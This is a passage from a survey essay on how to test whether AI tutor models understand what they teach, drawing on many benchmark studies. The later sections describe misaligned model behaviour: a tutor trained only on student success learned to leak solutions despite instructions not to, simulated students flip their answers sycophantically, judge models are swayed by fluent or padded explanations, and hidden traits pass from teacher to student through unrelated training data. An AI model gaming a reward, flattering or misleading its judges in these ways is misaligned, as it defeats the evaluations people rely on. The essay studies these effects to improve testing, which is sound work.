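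Low gains are also unreliable evidence that a teacher lacks understanding. In physics, chemistry, biology and geography, students scored lower after a lesson from any of three strong models than with the question alone. Adding only the topic names to the question also lowered their scores in these subjects. For example, the student's physics score fell from 71.93% to 68.85% after lessons from GPT-5, and to 66.73% with only the topic names. GPT-5's lessons helped somewhat, but not enough to make up for whatever harm the topics did. A small model may get distracted when its input contains a lot besides the question.

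Worked examples didn't help the teachers either. When Li and colleagues gave them three for each topic, the students' gains in mathematics fell. With Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, the gain dropped from 7.12 points to 2.69, less than students got from the names of the topics. In the transcripts the researchers read, the teachers had started correcting mistakes on the particular examples instead of teaching the general idea.

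The match between teacher and student may also matter. In *EducationQ*, Shi, Liang and Xu (2025) had 14 models teach Llama 3.1 70B, using 1,498 questions from two difficult benchmarks. The student gained most when Llama 3.1 70B was also the teacher, improving by 11.01 points, compared with 6.14 under the 405-billion-weight version and 3.81 under Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model may find its own style of explanation easy to follow, but that can't fully explain the result. Llama 3.1 70B also beat two other teachers when the student was one of those two models, and one of them, Mistral Nemo, produced no gain when it taught a copy of itself.

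### When the learners are people

Student models are trained on much of the same text as their teachers, so a hint that works on them may not work on a person. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI tutors on people practising for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. They randomly assigned 2,383 students to spend an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching educational videos unrelated to the exam. Former GRE question writers wrote new tests for students to take before and after the hour, and no tutor saw the second test. The company Handshake AI ran and funded the study.

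Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two extra right answers on a 27-question test. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. The researchers had decided to treat any difference within about 4.1 points as equivalence. That margin is generous, at two-thirds of the AI tutors' gain over videos, but the interval fits well inside it. The researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal part of the exam alone.

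For an examiner, the comparison among the AI tutors matters more. Gemma 4 31B, a small model that cost about 7 cents a session, passed the test of equivalence with human tutors on its own. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21.24 a session and produced about the same gain as a model that cost a twentieth as much. Expert tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems, and some models that did badly in these comparisons still produced gains that matched those of the human tutors. On the quantitative questions, students wrote more messages when their tutor replied faster, students who wrote more got more practice problems right, and students who got more right gained more. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed helps explain why models with poor lesson plans did so well, which would mean that a tutor's score depends partly on how quickly it replies.

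These results would also make sense if all 13 models understood the material. GRE mathematics is at about the level of secondary school, and once every tutor knows enough, more knowledge may make no difference to how much students learn. Hill, Rowan and Ball found this with all but the least knowledgeable first-grade teachers. To decide between these explanations, Northcutt and colleagues would have needed a group that spent the hour on practice problems without a tutor, which they acknowledge they did not have. If people learned as much from a sheet of problems with an answer key, the gains of those who had tutors would be no evidence that the tutors understood anything.

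*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an earlier trial by other researchers, in which 839 Turkish high school students practised mathematics on an online platform. Some could use plain GPT-4, others could use GPT-4 with instructions to act as a tutor, and a control group had no AI. Students with plain GPT-4 solved more of the practice problems than the control group. On a later exam without help, they scored 0.19 standard deviations below the control group, while students with the tutoring version scored 0.01 below. Both versions ran on the same model, so a difference in how well GPT-4 understood mathematics can't explain the gap between the two GPT-4 groups.

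When an AI tutor works, much of the credit may belong to the people who wrote its instructions and designed the course. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), university teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, and the tools improved the results of 7,200 students on supervised exams, so the instructors and the models share the credit. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on tutoring by language models and finds that such tutoring can help people learn, depending on how the tutor structures the lesson, how engaged the learner is and how researchers measure learning. It finds very little evidence on whether learners can apply what they learned to new kinds of problem or remember it later, though these results would best show whether a tutor had conveyed understanding-why.

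*When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi et al., NeurIPS 2025) tested more directly whether models that solve problems well also pass on their knowledge. In the study, 118 people discussed with a model how to approach a problem and then had to carry out the solution alone. Models with better benchmark scores tended to help people more, but the relationship was uneven, with marked exceptions. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can convey its knowledge, and a person's success afterwards is only a rough guide to how well the model could have solved the problem itself.

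### A teacher that starts with the solution

Researchers have also built teachers that don't need to solve the problems. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model each problem with its solution and trained it only to write an explanation connecting the two. They compare this with human teachers, who can usually look up the solution and concentrate on explaining it.

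The training rewards an explanation according to its effect on a student model. Let q be the question, t the explanation and s the solution. The first part of the reward is

r₁ = average of log π(s | t, q) + α × minimum of log π(s | t, q),

where π is the probability that the student gives to each token of the solution after reading the explanation. The average is high when the explanation makes the solution as a whole seem likely to the student. The minimum, with a weight α, keeps the teacher from neglecting a single token that the student still finds surprising.

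With this part alone, the best explanation of 1¾ ÷ ½ might be "the answer is 3½", which makes 3½ very likely and teaches nothing. The second part therefore penalizes steps that the student could not have seen coming:

r₂ = average of D(T‖S) + α × maximum of D(T‖S).

Here T is the teacher's set of probabilities for the next token of the explanation, worked out with the solution in view, and S is the student's, worked out from the question and the explanation so far. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two such sets are:

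D(T‖S) = Σ T(x) × log(T(x) / S(x)).

Suppose the teacher gives "3½" a probability of 0.9 as the next token, and the student gives it 0.01. That token alone contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.01), or about 4. If the teacher gives "halves" a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.4, the contribution is only about 0.1. The full reward is r₁ − λr₂, where λ sets the weight of the penalty for unexpected steps. A teacher earns the highest reward with explanations that lead to the solution through steps that are already likely under the student.

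Cetin and colleagues then trained new students on the teacher's explanations of about 17,000 problems. For comparison, they trained other students on DeepSeek-R1's explanations of the same problems, which another model had tidied up. DeepSeek-R1 is about a hundred times larger than the teacher. The table gives the students' average scores on three tests, two in mathematics and one in science.

| Source of the explanations | 7-billion-weight student (%) | 32-billion-weight student (%) |
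|---|---|---|
| None | 39.17 | 53.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.60 | 71.47 |
| The small teacher with the solutions | 49.50 | 73.23 |

The small teacher's lead is narrow. On one of the tests, a competition paper with 30 problems, it amounts to one extra problem for each student. Still, DeepSeek-R1 was not the better teacher even though it is much better at solving the problems, averaging 82.87% on the three tests, compared with 39.17% for the model from which the researchers made the small teacher. Cetin and colleagues say their small teachers cannot solve such problems effectively from scratch. The small teacher also worked on a puzzle it had not been trained for, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Students who learned from its explanations did better than a model that practised the puzzle directly.

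On Hills's account, the small teacher has shown that it can correctly explain a fact it already has, but not that it can work out the fact from the reason. A person who understands why 1¾ ÷ ½ is 3½ should be able to do both. To test for the second ability, an examiner has to withhold the solution from the teacher.

It is also uncertain what the students learned. They didn't read one lesson and answer a question, as in *TeachBench*. The training changed their weights, and thousands of long explanations may have taught them to work step by step more than they taught them any mathematics. Cetin and colleagues cite earlier research which argued that the structure of such texts may matter more than whether they are correct. (Training on another model's text can also pass on signals that no human reader would notice.)

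### Chess ideas from a program that can't explain them

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human, but it cannot explain its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from it that strong human players could learn.

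They began with positions in which AlphaZero had chosen one line of play over another. For each, they looked for a vector v, a list of numbers that picks out a pattern in the program's internal activity, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the activity at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same step of the rejected one. The pattern is therefore at least as strong all along the line AlphaZero preferred. The researchers favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to keep each idea simple, and then looked for other positions that showed the same pattern.

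The next check on the candidate ideas was a teaching test. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated an idea, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. They kept only ideas that the weaker version hadn't already mastered and could learn, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also discarded ideas that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

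Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were, and the researchers found the ideas hard to put into words. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board.

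| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Because the second set of puzzles was new, they couldn't have improved by remembering solutions, as the students in *Teach2Eval* could. This is some evidence that AlphaZero has ideas that apply across many positions and that other players can use, which would count towards understanding on a model-based account. But the researchers, not AlphaZero, found the ideas, selected the ones worth teaching and chose the examples. AlphaZero would have failed a test that required it to give the lesson itself, whatever it understands about chess.

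Four players are too few for a firm conclusion, and Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. They also point out that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for odd moves, not the particular ideas behind them. The researchers had checked for something similar in the weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. The same comparison with people would need a second group of grandmasters to study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before trying the new puzzles.

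## Testing how a model responds to a student's mistakes

Student learning depends on much besides the teacher, so an examiner may find out more about a model's understanding from how it responds to a student's mistakes than from how much the student learns. A reply to an unusual mistake has to fit what that student was thinking, so a memorized answer is less likely to work there than in a lesson that can be the same for everyone.

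Suppose a student answers that 1¾ ÷ ½ is 7/8. One teacher model replies, "Not quite. Turn the second fraction upside down and multiply, so 7/4 × 2/1 = 14/4 = 3½." The reply is correct, but the model could have sent the same reply to a student who answered 3¼ or 2¾, so it gives no sign that the model knows what this student did wrong.

Another teacher model replies with two questions: "If you cut 1¾ metres of ribbon into half-metre pieces, could you get less than one piece? And what is 1¾ ÷ 2?" The first shows the student that 7/8 can't be right, and the second helps to show why he wrote it. If he thinks that dividing by a half means halving, he will say 7/8 again, and may notice that dividing by 2 and by ½ shouldn't give the same answer. If he knows the rule but forgot to turn the ½ over, he may well forget again, work out 7/4 × 2/1, and say 3½. A model that comes up with the second question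 itself, rather than copying it from a stored lesson, has to work out which mistakes lead to 7/8 and what answer each would give to a different problem.

### Seven tasks for a mathematics tutor

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, divide a tutor's skills into three groups and test them with seven tasks.

- **Mathematical expertise.** The model solves word problems, and its score is the share of right answers. It also writes guiding questions for each step of a solution, which a program compares with reference questions by their wording.
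- **Understanding the student.** The model reads a student's worked solution and says whether it is correct. In another task it says which step contains the first mistake. In a third, it has to reach the right answer itself after a conversation in which the student proposed a wrong one.
- **Teaching.** The model writes the tutor's next message in a conversation, with either brief or detailed instructions on how to teach. A small scoring model compares the message with the one a human teacher wrote, and the tutor's score is how often the scoring model prefers its message.

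The researchers trained the scoring model to give higher scores to questions and hints than to messages that give away the answer. In a check on 482 examples, it scored an expert teacher's reply higher than a novice's 84% of the time. The table shows results, on a scale from 0 to 1, for six of the eight tutors when they were given brief instructions for the teaching task.

| Model | Solving problems | Judging whether a solution is correct | Finding the first mistake | Right answer after the student's wrong one | Teaching |
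|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro, a tutoring model | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| SocraticLM, a tutoring model | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Macina and colleagues conclude that solving and teaching trade off against each other. The clearest evidence is in the last two rows, where SocraticLM, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further as a tutor, teaches better than the original but solves fewer problems. Across all eight models, though, the correlation between solving and teaching is close to zero (−0.06), and LearnLM has the best score for solving and shares the best score for teaching. The trade-off seems to come from specialising a small model rather than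 from a general tendency of good solvers to teach badly.

The teaching score is poor evidence of understanding. Llama 3.2 3B got 40% of the problems wrong, yet the scoring model rated its messages above the human teachers' 64% of the time. A message like "Can you check your second step?" sounds like good teaching even when the second step is correct. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.50 to 0.82 when it was instructed to use nudges and guiding questions, which can't have improved its mathematics.

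The tasks about the student's work depend more on mathematics, but their scores need a baseline. For judging whether a solution is correct, the benchmark uses

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the solutions a model calls wrong that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that it catches. Half of the 2,004 solutions are wrong. A model that called every one of them wrong would have a precision of ½ and a recall of 1, which gives 0.67, the same as GPT-4o. Similarly, a model that never found a mistake would probably score about 0.50 for finding the first one, and only two of the eight models did better than that.

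### Whether good tutors have to be good solvers

In *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025) had ten models write a short tutorial for each of about 2,000 illustrated school science questions. GPT-4o played a pupil and marked the tutorials from 1 to 5 on criteria including clarity, the order of the steps and whether they encouraged reasoning. GPT-4o's own tutorials scored highest, at 4.88, and it answered 86.71% of the questions correctly. CogVLM2 answered 97.27% correctly, but its tutorials averaged only 2.30. Liu and colleagues conclude that good tutoring requires some ability to solve problems, but that this ability is not enough.

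The researchers suggest that models like CogVLM2 may have memorised the questions during training. If so, the tutorials did what a teaching test should do, revealing answer-matching that the models' correct answers had hidden. But CogVLM2 may only be bad at writing tutorials. When the researchers trained another weak tutor, Qwen2-VL-2B, on pairs of better and worse tutorials, its score rose from 1.68 to 3.35, and it probably learned more about writing tutorials than about science. The model used as the judge also gave its own tutorials the highest score. And since no student made a mistake that the tutor had to address, a tutor could have scored well by reciting a memorised lesson.

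One study finds that teaching needs the ability to solve problems, and the other finds that the two compete. Both findings can be true, because training a model only to solve problems could make it teach worse, even if it needs that ability to teach.

Llama 3.2 3B's results in *MathTutorBench* are harder to reconcile with the science study, because the model was the weakest solver but shared the top score for teaching. The results probably differ because the studies marked teaching differently. A model needs some knowledge of the subject to set out an explanation in the right order, but none to hold back the answer. Neither study compares a model's teaching on problems it can solve with its teaching on problems it can't. That comparison would better show whether the model's teaching draws on its grasp of the problem, because its general manner would be the same in both cases.

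### Whether the reply depends on the student

If a model fits its reply to the student's mistake, hiding the mistake should change the reply. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested this with 75 episodes from a program that teaches children to solve equations. Each episode included the student's correct steps, incorrect steps, the next step the program suggested, the skills involved and any hints on the screen. They removed one of these at a time and asked Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o what a tutor should say.

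The researchers converted each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how much the replies' meaning changed when the information was missing. To estimate how much change to expect by chance, they shuffled the replies 1,000 times and measured again. Only one of the 15 comparisons was statistically significant, which was the change in Llama3-70B's replies when it wasn't given the student's incorrect steps (p = 0.035).

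This is weak evidence even for Llama3-70B. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. But the test is also strict. The shuffling mostly pairs replies from different episodes, so removing a piece of information has to change the reply more than switching to another episode typically would. The test could easily miss a model that adapted to the student by changing "check your subtraction" to "check your division".

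In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave five small tutor models a correct diagnosis of a student's misconception, a deliberately wrong one, or none. GPT-5-mini played the student and attempted a new problem after the tutoring. It succeeded 76.6% of the time when the tutor had the right diagnosis, 80.8% when the tutor had the wrong one, and 78.5% when the tutor had none. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

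The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered whatever the tutor said. An excellent teacher could produce the same result by noticing from the student's work that the diagnosis was wrong, but that is unlikely here because in a separate test the best of the five models picked the right misconception from a list of 55 only 54.5% of the time.

The same study shows that noticing a mistake and diagnosing it are different abilities. Mistral-7B was the best of the five models at telling right student answers from wrong ones in a mixed set, but the worst at diagnosing mistakes, with at most 25.5% correct.

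The measured success rate of tutoring also depends on how the conversations are marked. In another 2,250 of these conversations, a language model acting as judge counted 81.3% as successes, while a program that looked for the exact expected answer counted 42.1%. People who marked a sample of 100 clear conversations agreed closely with the judge and passed 88%, while the program passed 52%.

### Knowing what students find hard

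A good tutor also anticipates what students will find difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult each question was. The questions came from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test. The researchers compared the models' estimates with difficulty ratings based on real test-takers' results.

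The models' difficulty estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real ratings, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. Models that were better at solving questions were not reliably better at estimating their difficulty. GPT-5 answered 92% of the SAT mathematics questions correctly, but its difficulty estimates for them had a correlation of 0.25 with the real ratings, compared with 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The models' estimates also tended to agree with one another more than with the human results.

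Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Many questions that are hard for people were easy for nearly all the models. In SAT mathematics, more than 90% of the models solved about a third of the questions that people found hardest. These results are a reason for caution about simulated students in general, though the one that Lee and colleagues used did perform poorly, as intended, solving only 6.6% of the new problems without a tutor.

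A model that predicts every student will find 1¾ ÷ ½ easy may still understand the division perfectly well, just as people with an expert blind spot understand a subject but underestimate how hard it is for beginners.

### Expert teachers and recent models

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compares how expert teachers, novice teachers and seven models replied to the same students' mistakes. Human annotators had marked each reply for whether it identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the student what to do next. The larger models scored close to the experts on average, and the novices did clearly worse. The models' replies were longer and more polite than the experts', and generally pressed students less to check their answers and explain their reasoning. Replies that pressed for accuracy or reasoning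 tended to get higher marks, while more polite replies tended to get slightly lower ones.

When a wrong answer like 7/8 has two possible causes, a tutor needs to press the student to explain, so the models may miss information by being reluctant to do this. But a model can write replies that score well and still be poor at diagnosing mistakes. Mistral 7B did consistently well in this comparison, while the Mistral-7B model that Lee and colleagues tested was the worst of their models at identifying misconceptions.

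Newer models show the same separation. *RegulaTutor* (Li, Han et al., 2026) tested five of them on 1,000 cases, each with 199 records of one learner's past work. The models had to find relevant facts in the records, diagnose the learner's difficulty and teach accordingly.

| Model | Finding evidence (%) | Diagnosis (%) | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 41.5 | 48.2 | 3.11 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.4 | 45.5 | 3.41 |
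| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 | 37.7 | 3.56 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 56.4 | 29.3 | 3.03 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2 | 25.8 | 3.05 |

GPT-5.6 Sol got the highest teaching score, although fewer than two in five of its diagnoses were correct. When the researchers ran Gemini 3.7 Flash inside tutoring software they had designed, its diagnosis score fell to 37.6% and its teaching score rose to 3.92. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash scored the teaching, and it evidently gave high scores for something other than correct diagnoses.

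*Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used an automated marker to assess replies from four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant. The models scored between 91.5% and 100% for recognising that the student had made a mistake, but only 72.5% to 78% for locating it and 46.5% to 63.5% for giving the student a clear next step. The recognition scores mean little because the conversations came from a collection in which, as Lee and colleagues point out, every student had made a mistake.

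Models have improved on some of these tests. *TutorBench* (2025) includes only cases on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%, and the best score at its launch was 55.65%. Muse Spark has since reached 68.55% on Scale Labs' leaderboard. The models averaged 53.4% for judging the steps in a student's work and 37.4% for offering alternative solutions, examples and analogies.

Researchers still seldom check whether a tutor acts on its estimate of a student. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 20 had the tutor explicitly estimate what the learner knew or felt. In 14 of those, the tutor used the estimate to choose what to do next. Adak and colleagues add that building such an estimate into a tutor doesn't show that it works. An estimate can be accurate without changing how the tutor teaches.

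### Knowledge of students and knowledge of the subject

Difficulty estimates measure what a model knows about learners, not whether it understands the mathematics. The same is largely true of tests that ask it to match common mistakes to their usual causes. A model could learn from teachers' notes that students who write 7/8 have usually halved, without understanding division itself. It could also understand division but know nothing about how children misunderstand it.

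Finding the first wrong step depends much more on understanding the subject. Suppose a student converts 1¾ metres to 175 centimetres, divides by 50 to get 3 remainder 25, and writes 3.25. The conversion and division are correct, but the last step repeats the mistake behind the answer 3¼. Knowing what students usually get wrong might help a model find the mistake faster, but it can find it just by understanding what the remainder means.

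Judging an unfamiliar method requires even less knowledge of students. A student might divide 1¾ by ½ by turning over the first fraction instead of the second, multiplying, and then turning over the result. He writes 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7, and then 7/2, or 3½. A model that only matches his work against the standard rule will mark this as a mistake, but the method always works. Here, 2/7 is the fraction of 1¾ that fits into ½, and turning it over gives the number of halves that fit into 1¾.

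The opposite case is a right answer reached by bad reasoning, such as the 3½ quarter-pies that some of Ma's American teachers arrived at. In *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash caught 43 of the 61 students (70.5%) who had reached a right answer through a misconception. It also wrongly found a misconception in about 198 of the 2,221 students (8.9%) whose reasoning was sound, so roughly four out of five students it flagged had reasoned correctly. An earlier study, *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), found that Llama models caught 82% to 84% of such misconceptions but accepted only 55% to 68% of the sound reasoning. A model can catch many mistakes by flagging everything, so an examiner has to include good solutions among the bad ones.

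These tasks are closer to marking than to teaching. Asking the student who wrote 7/8 for the answer to 1¾ ÷ 2 requires knowledge of both division and students, so a model that doesn't produce this question may lack either. If it can still find the mistake in the centimetres and explain why the upside-down method works, it more likely lacks knowledge of students.

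## How teaching tests can be gamed, and designs that resist it

A teacher model can pass a teaching test without understanding what it teaches, even if nobody means to cheat. The easiest way is to tell the student the answer.

### Answer leakage

If a tutor gives away the answer, the measured learning gain rises just as it would after a successful lesson. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) measured how often tutor models do this. The tutors discussed 500 mathematics problems with a small student model for which the problems were hard, and a separate model judged whether the tutor had given away the solution.

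| Tutor | Student's gain (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9 |

The three tutors with the largest gains in the study also leaked the most solutions. The gain alone doesn't show how a tutor achieved it. For example, Qwen2.5-14B and the 7B model with the penalty had nearly the same gain, but one leaked solutions almost three times as often as the other.

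The penalty belongs to the reward that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used to train the 7B model:

r = s + λ(p − 1).

Here s is the share of the student's answers that are right after the conversation, p is 1 if every judge model accepts the teaching and 0 if any rejects it, and λ is the size of the penalty. When λ was 0, only the student's success counted, and the tutor learned to give the solution away in nine out of ten conversations despite instructions not to.

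Some tutors gave away the answer in pieces, with questions like "2+3=?". In the running example, a tutor might ask, "What is 7/4 × 2/1?" The student then has only the multiplication left to do, but a judge who looks for 3½ in the tutor's words won't find it. A more sensitive check is to cut the lesson off early and see whether a fresh model can solve the problem from that part alone.

In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that this check can mislead if the model doing it has the answer key. They gave a small model the answers to 1,000 school word problems and had it write explanations. After reading the first tenth of an explanation, the model answered correctly 99.7% of the time with the key and 12.6% without it. The lower figure was about the same as for explanations the model had written without a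 key. The early answers came from the key rather than the explanations, so an examiner has to hide the key from whoever does the checking.

A surer remedy is to hide the test problem from the teacher, as Li and colleagues did in *TeachBench*. But the teacher can still give the student a method. If every hidden problem is a division of fractions, "turn the second fraction upside down and multiply" will solve them all, so some problems must require more than that rule.

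### Students that correct themselves

A student model may also improve because it knew the answer all along. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had seven models play students who had given a wrong answer because of a known misconception. Each student then got one of three kinds of feedback. It addressed the misconception, addressed a different one, or just pointed out that the answer was wrong. The researchers scored the students with

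selective flip score = F₁ − ½(F₂ + F₃),

where F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the shares of students that switched to the right answer after each kind. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, which gives a score of about 0.02. A student like this that had answered 7/8 would probably find 3½ after almost any reply.

The test is a little harsh, because it showed the models only the wrong answer they had supposedly given, not the misconception behind it. But when the researchers had them first write reasoning for the wrong answer, the stronger models wrote reasoning that fitted the misconception, and then dropped it just as readily.

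Do and colleagues raised one small model's score by 0.555 by training it on examples of students who hold on to a mistake until someone addresses it. *AdaTutor* (2026) describes a simulated student with an explicit record of what it knows, and the record changed only after relevant feedback. When a tutor simply revealed an answer, the student repeated it, but its accuracy was 7.5% once the researchers removed the answer. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes making a model forget the subject before it plays a novice student.

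These students improve only when the teacher addresses the misconception on their list, so they may not improve after a good explanation that the test's designers didn't anticipate.

### Stored lessons

An examiner can rule out a lesson recited from memory by changing the mathematics so that the memorized lesson is wrong. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does this to a well-known set of word problems by giving +, −, × and ÷ new meanings in each problem.

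*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested models on arithmetic with nine kinds of altered rule, such as swapping the meanings of the signs or adding a constant to every result. When given the rule but no examples, GPT-5 got 83.7% right. Models had more trouble when they had to work out the rule from examples, and often went back to ordinary arithmetic.

A model's score can depend heavily on how the examiner writes the new rule. After 64 examples, Qwen2.5 14B got 35.5% right when familiar signs had swapped meanings, but 99.1% when letters stood for the operations, as in 5 A 4. A test that redefines ÷ therefore partly measures whether a model can suppress a habit. A new symbol is fairer, because a teacher could understand a new operation and still slip back into the old one when the sign is familiar.

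Even if a test uses a new symbol, so that the model can't copy an existing lesson about it, the model can still follow a decent general lesson plan from its training text (state the rule, work an example, have the student try one).

### Pleasing the judge

Many teaching tests have a language model mark the lessons, and a lesson can earn marks by sounding right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models a picture, a question about it and an answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers given without an explanation, but only 29.7% when a plausible explanation was included. Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques worked no better than plain ones. Empty text in the form of an explanation didn't make the judges more lenient, so they were responding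 to the content.

The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. To separate a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues calculated

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)],

where W and R are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more leniency. On average the explanations lowered c by about 0.4 and left d′ almost unchanged. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so an examiner who looked only at accuracy would miss the change.

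Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation. The study also used pictures, and a judge can check a sum more easily than a medical scan. I still expect some judges to accept a smooth lesson that ends in 3¼ but reject 3¼ on its own.

Length also influences judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judge models preferred answers padded with filler, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The automated examiner overvalued style and length, and sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as close to a pass. The human examiners weren't fooled, but they feared that inexperienced lawyers would be, much as Dr Fox's audiences were.

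Cai and colleagues found that warning the judges to be careful, or having them answer the question first, gave only limited and uneven protection. An examiner can do better by testing each judge on a fluent but wrong lesson, using judges from several model families, and having a program mark whatever it can. But a program can recognise only what the examiner anticipated, so a teacher who explained 1¾ ÷ ½ as the slope of a line might get no credit.

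### Hidden signals

A student model sometimes picks up something from its teacher that no reader could find in the text, which is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone, changing its weights through further training. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose cats.

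Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then had it answer 11,000 requests unrelated to counting. When they trained a student on those answers, its letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

This could mislead an examiner who fine-tunes students on a teacher's lessons, as Cetin and colleagues did. If teacher and student began as copies of the same model, the student might get better at fractions for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanations. The danger doesn't arise in this form when the student only reads the lesson in its prompt, because its weights stay the same, or when the student is a person. (*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) studies links between numbers and animal names in models with fixed weights, but such a link is a long way from a skill.)

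Using students from another model family removes most of the risk. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the letter-counting experiment across families, the student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control student. But some transfer between families still occurs. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote number lists that led another Qwen model to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and led a Llama model to do so in a few percent.

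*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of small models. Among students whose preference for the teacher's animal rose above that of every control, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points when a Pythia model taught a copy of itself and 2.5 when teacher and student had different architectures. To detect the remaining transfer, an examiner can fine-tune a second group of students on the same teacher's writing about something else. If those students also get better at fractions, the improvement shouldn't be credited to the lessons.

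### Training on the test

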